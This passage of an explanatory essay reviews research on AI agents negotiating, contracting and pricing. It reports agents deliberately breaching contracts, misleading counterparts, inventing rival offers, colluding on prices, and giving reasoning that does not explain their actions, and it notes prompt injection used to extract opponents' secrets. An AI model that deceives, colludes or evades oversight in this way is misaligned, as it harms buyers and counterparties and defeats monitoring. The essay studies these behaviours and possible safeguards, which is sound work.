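The natural-language contracts on the board were enforced automatically. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) studied contracts that neither side was forced to keep. Their agents played a customer and a catering supplier over 11 weeks that alternated between payment and production. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed at random and some supplies spoiled or never arrived.

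To test whether agents keep agreements, separately from how they bargain, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts. In one set of games, the partner was a program that kept the contract until it saw a breach, then stopped cooperating. It resembled DeepMind's agents that cut off offenders, and it also worked from formal terms.

All three models broke their contracts with this partner before it had done anything wrong, in between 16 per cent of games (Gemini 3.6 Flash as supplier) and 90 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol as customer), with Claude Opus 5 in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier had no more deliveries to refuse. DeepMind's learned deviator also broke agreements when retaliation could no longer hurt it. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 as customer, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract. A deposit covering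 the final payment would have removed the incentive to withhold it.

A breach could also be accidental. A supplier whose ingredients spoil may be unable to deliver, and the customer sees only that the food is missing. Even a program designed to comply broke its contract in 2.8 per cent of games as supplier. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and Zimmermann classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56 per cent of suppliers'. A strict test for breach doesn't distinguish accidental from deliberate breaches, so a contract with a severe penalty needs terms for accidents.

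When the agents negotiated their own contracts, they rarely included fallback clauses unless the prompt encouraged it. Only 77 per cent of the contracts gave two compliant parties at least a 95 per cent chance of success, so the rest were risky even for honest agents. A model translated the agreements into formal terms, and a manual check found no errors in the translations, though the rules required agents to state the core terms explicitly.

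When the prompt told agents not to breach first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. But suppliers then earned much less. A supplier's owner who wants the extra profit can leave the instruction out, and the customer can't see what the owner wrote in the prompt.

### Payments that change what is worth doing

A contract can also leave every move available and attach a payment to the bad ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

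Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting too yields 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, and the same is true for any payment above 1.

In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract and then voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if every agent accepted it, and the program then enforced the payments. The researchers compared this with other ways to support cooperation, using six models that played in every combination. In the table, 0 per cent is the result when every agent defects and 100 per cent is the result when every agent cooperates.

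| Support for cooperation | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Enforceable payment contracts | 80% |

Contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller form of reputation can all, in theory, sustain full cooperation among rational players, but the models did much better when a program enforced the agreement than when they had to judge strangers by their records. Adding more history made reputation less effective, perhaps because the models had trouble using the extra information.

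Repeated play did better in a simulation in which people gradually switched to the models that earned more, reaching 99 per cent, about the same as contracts. Firms that deal with each other regularly may therefore need less outside enforcement, provided their agents are capable and nobody knows which deal will be the last. The game could end at random after any round, which prevented the kind of last-payment breach that GPT-5.6 Sol committed.

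Enforcement also can't correct a badly chosen payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In a trust game, the rate was between 50 and 67 per cent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 83 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues also had the program collect every payment at no cost, whereas real firms need someone else to collect payments.

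### Signed mandates for payments

For purchases, the payment system can do part of that work. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases made by agents, relies on mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. An open checkout mandate records the user's limits and goals before the agent chooses a purchase, and a closed one follows once the purchase is final.

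The user signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that obtains informed consent. The merchant must verify that the agent is approved to buy these particular items, and its payment processor must verify that the payment credential covers this checkout. If the user had signed a price limit, these checks could have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase. Refusing a payment outside the mandate is the closest commercial equivalent to removing forbidden moves, since the agent can still ask for the purchase but can't complete it.

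Merchants sign as well as users. PayPal describes an earlier version of the scheme in which the merchant signs the cart to guarantee fulfilment and the user signs to approve it. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's authorisation, so the user's signature also covers the merchant's. Neither side can easily claim later that it agreed to a different price.

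These signatures control the buyer's money more than the seller's conduct. If a seller signs for one-week delivery at a price of 80 and ships in three weeks, the signed cart and the carrier's records prove the breach. The buyer still needs a refund, but signing the cart doesn't set aside money for one.

### What the law adds

A buyer that can't get its money back automatically may have to sue, and the court must first accept that two programs made a contract. Legal recognition of automated contracting is older than language models. According to a United Nations document, an international convention expressly recognised it in 2005, and some countries had done so well before.

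The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) says it covers artificial intelligence, "smart contracts" and transactions between machines. A model law has legal force only where a state enacts it.

The UNCITRAL text applies to systems that can act without human review, whether or not their output is predictable. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed its formation. Under Article 6, it is not invalid solely because its terms are in computer code. A court can still reject a contract for other reasons, such as fraud or terms too vague to enforce. The text covers electronic messages in general and doesn't require code, so two agents could form a contract in ordinary sentences if they meet the usual rules of contract law.

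Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. A firm therefore can't escape a bad deal just by saying that its model made a mistake.

States can also adopt an exception, Article 8. It prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the goods cost the seller 65 and its agent offers them at 60. The buyer doesn't know the cost and has no reason to suspect an error, so the seller would probably have to honour the price. If the agent offers them at 1, the buyer should probably realise that something has gone wrong. A buyer that caused the low offer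 with a prompt injection would have an even weaker claim.

None of these articles sets a penalty for late delivery or defines "soon." Other contract law has to do that, and using it takes time and money. Few buyers would sue over a loss of 15 from a late delivery. A program could protect the buyer without a lawsuit by holding a deposit and releasing it when the carrier confirms delivery.

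## Do formal offers prevent deception and collusion?

Formal offers prevent some deception and collusion, but not all of it. A seller that can send only a price and a delivery date can't invent a rival buyer, plead hardship, hide commands to the buyer's model in a message, or write to other sellers to fix a price. These restrictions are the safety case for closing the text channel. But agents can still mislead each other with offers, and sellers can keep prices high just by watching what the others charge.

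### What a form keeps out

How much protection a structured offer gives depends on what its fields accept. A price field that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 150 can't contain a sentence, but a comments box can, and the other side's model will read whatever is in it. Even with a strict form, an agent that looks up market prices on the web may find injected instructions there.

If the designer closes those gaps, an opponent can't talk an agent into revealing its secrets, as entrants in the MIT-led competition did with prompt injection. Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* describes how one contestant used such a trick to learn opponents' priorities. Agents also reveal secrets without being tricked. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, agents selling houses disclosed their lowest price despite instructions not to. A form with no field for the seller's limit prevents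 both kinds of disclosure.

Restricting agents to formal offers also prevents disclosures that would help both sides. In one selected example from *Who Should Know What?*, two agents trade units of two resources. When each knows only its own values, they swap one unit of each resource and get half of the possible gain. When each also learns how the other ranks the resources, they swap two of each and get all of it. Exact values reduce the total gain to 75 per cent of the maximum, because one agent uses them to demand two units for one. A designer could add a field for rankings to the form, but a negotiator could enter false rankings, whereas the experimenters supplied true ones.

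Pressure is harder to prevent. An opponent can't beg or threaten through a price field, but it can repeat the same price until the deadline. An agent's owner can also apply pressure through the prompt, which the offer format doesn't restrict.

### How often agents mislead in text

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a free message. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether both agents, one or neither knew the other's price limit. A model that could see both limits rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even against one's own interest. An agent that kept quiet without misleading anyone scored 2.

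When only one agent knew both sides' price limits, its average honesty score ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across models. Agents often made misleading claims but rarely lied outright. In one session where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

Agents don't seem to have gained much from these claims. When the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 still took 70 per cent of the surplus, and those on Qwen3.5-9B took 58 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the dishonesty brought no gain. But the experiment didn't include informed agents that were prevented from misleading, and such agents might have done even worse. The researchers also found that the less honest models earned about as much on average as the others. This was almost inevitable, because each model played against itself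 and nearly every session ended in a deal, so the two sides' shares had to average about half.

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), sellers knew about a transmission fault that would lower the price. An automated monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models, and flagged some sellers several times in one session. Sellers got higher prices when nobody monitored them. Some of the models that Shah and colleagues tested, especially o4-mini, invented outside alternatives to strengthen their position.

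Rates of lying also depend on what counts as a lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the intentions that agents announced in a sustainability game with what they did on the next turn. Their actions differed from their announcements in 44 per cent of cases when they had no permission to lie and in 65 per cent when they did. Some of these agents may have changed their plans after announcing them. Direct betrayals, which the paper calls backstabbing, made up only 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements.

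Closing the text channel would stop all of these statements, but the buyer would still get a vehicle with a faulty transmission, because a seller that can send only a price and a date can't disclose the fault. A required field for known defects would help more. The seller could lie in that field, but the entry would have a precise meaning that the buyer could compare with a mechanic's report.

### Misleading with offers alone

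Negotiators can also mislead through what they ask for. Park and colleagues point out that Facebook's 2017 agents, which negotiated over books, hats and balls, learned to feign interest in items they didn't want so that they could later "concede" them. Those agents could write messages, but the same tactic works with formal offers alone.

The Automated Negotiation League made this the theme of its 2026 contest. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), two agents bargain under alternating offers, with no messages, and each also submits an estimate of the other's utility function. Agent A's score is

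adv_A + τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B).

The first term is A's gain over its reservation value, as a fraction of the largest gain it could have made. The second is A's share of one extra point, which the agents divide according to how accurately each has estimated the other's preferences. A's accuracy is τ_A = ½(1 + d), where d is Kendall's rank correlation between A's estimate of B's preferences and B's actual preferences. The correlation is 1 if the estimate ranks every deal correctly and −1 if it reverses the order.

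Suppose A's estimate has a correlation of 0.6 and B's has −0.2. Then τ_A is 0.8 and τ_B is 0.4, so A gets two-thirds of the extra point. If B's estimate had been as accurate as A's, each would have got half. An agent with no estimate gets none of the point, so MiCRO, which has no opponent model, would do badly on this part of the score. An opponent could also read MiCRO's ranking from the order of its offers.

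The rules illustrate deception with an example in which Anna and Bart divide a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart has the opposite tastes. Suppose the favourite fruit is worth 6 to each of them, apples 3 and the least favourite 1. Anna already knows what Bart likes. She makes three bids, and Bart rejects the first two.

| Anna's bid | Worth to Anna | Worth to Bart |
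|---|---|---|
| Anna takes bananas and apples, Bart takes cherries | 4 | 1 |
| Anna takes bananas and cherries, Bart takes apples | 7 | 3 |
| Anna takes apples and cherries, Bart takes bananas | 9 | 6 |

Anna asked for bananas in her first two bids, so if Bart counts how often each fruit appears, he will think bananas are her favourite. Each of her bids was better for her than the one before, but the last looks to him like a painful concession, and he accepts it. If he had known her tastes, he might have held out for half of the apples, which would have given them 7.5 each.

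Anna could have written "I love bananas" without risk, but if Bart had accepted her first bid, she would have been stuck with 4. Binding offers therefore make this kind of deception riskier. The added risk isn't large for someone who knows the other side well, since Anna could be fairly sure that Bart would refuse a deal worth 1 to him.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) ranks 40 agents on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent came first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 came second with 5,092, and the organisers' default agent came last with 1,245. The default agent had finished first or second in every trial run listed in *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), where it faced only three or four others. Individual results in those trials ranged from 0 to 10,000. If results varied as much on the leaderboard, where each agent played about 1,280 sessions, the standard error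 of an agent's average would be roughly 70 to 130 points, so the 62-point gap between the top two could be luck.

The leaderboard is also not the final ranking. Snake, which placed third, was not on the list of agents due to run in the official competition. Each agent has a single score, which doesn't show how much it gained from misleading opponents and how much from ordinary bargaining.

Refusing an offer can also mislead. Bergemann and colleagues found that effective sellers lower their prices in steps to discriminate between buyers, since buyers that value the goods highly tend to accept early while others wait. A buyer that would pay 100 can reject 95 to look like one that would pay only 80.

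Training can also shift the harm from the messages to the offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to maximise its own profit. In one version, the trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When they trained one model to play both roles, its messages remained nearly the same bland pleasantries, but its offers went past the other side's limit. Removing the text would have changed little here, but checking prices against each side's limit would have blocked the losses.

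### Sellers with and without a message channel

Collusion harms someone outside the conversation, usually a buyer. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether sellers need to exchange messages to collude. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round. A trade took place when a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price, and the buyer paid the average of the two.

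In half the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. In further tests, a model checked these messages for signs of collusion, or the sellers' prompt included a warning from the chief executive that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were too low.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
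| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, the sellers tried to coordinate more often and their asking prices converged above $90, but they didn't profit from this over the whole session. Dividing each profit by the margin over $80 suggests about 43 of a possible 150 trades took place with messages, and 79 without. By this rough estimate, buyers lost more from trades that never happened than from higher prices. The main comparison used only 10 sessions per condition, and the confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit. The evidence that messages increase attempts to collude is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make collusion profitable.

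Pressure from the owner raised prices more than the message channel did. The overseer lowered prices when the owner applied no pressure, but made almost no difference otherwise. Sellers had been warned that they were being watched and could lose their licence, and this warning may have affected prices more than the overseer's reading of their messages did.

### How prices can replace messages

Suppose two sellers can each supply the delivery buyer's weekly order at a cost of 65, and the buyer pays up to 100. If both charge 95 and each wins the order half the time, each earns 15 a week on average. A seller that cuts its price to 94 wins the whole order and earns 29. But if its rival then charges 66 from that point on, and the first seller has to match it, each earns only 0.5 a week. The first seller would then have gained 14 in one week and lost 14.5 in every week after it.

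Let δ be the value of next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price at 95 is better when

15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 29 + 0.5δ / (1 − δ),

which holds if δ is at least about 0.49. Neither seller has to propose anything. Each only has to see what the other charged last week and expect a price war if it undercuts.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, set up this kind of market for nine language models. Two or three firms chose prices simultaneously for 300 rounds. They couldn't send messages, but they saw their rivals' previous prices and their own profit so far. With two firms, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that would maximise joint profit was about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion as

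Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Adding a third firm makes coordination harder, but all three proprietary models still kept prices above the competitive level.

Patience raises prices, as the arithmetic predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices 57 per cent above the benchmark, compared with 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When the GPT-5-mini agents cared only about the present, prices fell 29 per cent below the benchmark. Telling the patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, had the same effect. This is encouraging, but the instruction helps buyers only if the sellers' owners include it.

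Mixing different models is a less dependable remedy for collusion. The same paper describes a larger model setting a high price and a smaller one following it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews other studies in which agents exchanged no messages, including an experiment in which two firms divided a market, each withdrawing from the product its rival could make more cheaply.

These are posted prices that every seller can see. In a private negotiation, a seller may never learn what its rivals offered, so it can't tell when to punish them. A marketplace could hide or delay rivals' offers to prevent this form of collusion. That would disrupt the mechanism more directly than banning messages, but honest sellers would also know less about the market.

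### What a transcript can prove

Banning messages can also deprive an overseer of evidence. Two sellers that both charge 95 may be colluding, or they may have similar costs. A message proposing that everyone hold at 95 is much stronger evidence of collusion. Agents can be quite open in such messages. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents with a private channel in a bluffing game used it to coordinate in all 31 games examined.

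Agents' words may not explain their actions. Lee and Park had a model extract the causes that each pricing agent cited in its written reasoning, such as a rival's price. They then tested statistically which variables predicted the agent's next price. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but poorly explained what drove its prices. With three firms, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behaviour perfectly, but its prices stayed above the competitive level.

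They conclude that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard. That conclusion is sound, but the results don't support the stronger claim in their subtitle, that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. An overseer who read that the most collusive model wanted to cooperate would have had a good reason to investigate. The perfect match for GPT-5 is also a modest result, because the three-firm test checked only whether an agent mentioned the rivals whose prices predicted its own. An agent could pass by writing "firm B charged 1.80" every round without saying why it kept its own price high.

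Messages and private reasoning are separate kinds of evidence. A marketplace can keep every message, but the agent's owner usually holds the reasoning, as Meta held Cicero's intents. A designer can therefore ban messages and still require owners to log their agents' reasoning, if someone can make sure the logs are complete.

Even a complete transcript may not be enough to identify a lie. The judge that rated honesty for Miceli-Barone and colleagues had access to both sides' limits, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't have. The price record would at least show whether a seller that wrote "I can't go below 80" later accepted 70.

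### Which channel is easier to audit?

To find out, experimenters could run markets in which they know who is cheating. They would tell some sellers to keep prices high together and others to compete, and give some a known defect to conceal. Auditors would then try to identify the cheats. One group would see the full record, including messages, and another would see the same record without them. Any difference in accuracy between these groups would come from the messages. A third group would also see the agents' private reasoning.

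The experimenters would also have to run sessions in which the agents never had a message channel, because having one can change how much they cheat. Suppose 100 of 1,000 markets without messages are collusive, and auditors catch 30 and miss 70. In another 1,000 markets with messages, 150 are collusive, and auditors catch 110 and miss 40. Messages would then have increased collusion but reduced the amount that went undetected. Whether that is a better outcome depends on how much harm the sellers did before they were caught and how many honest sellers the auditors accused.

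Only some of the agents should know that auditors will read their messages and reasoning. If that text is useful only when agents don't expect an audit, a marketplace that announces its audits can't rely on it.
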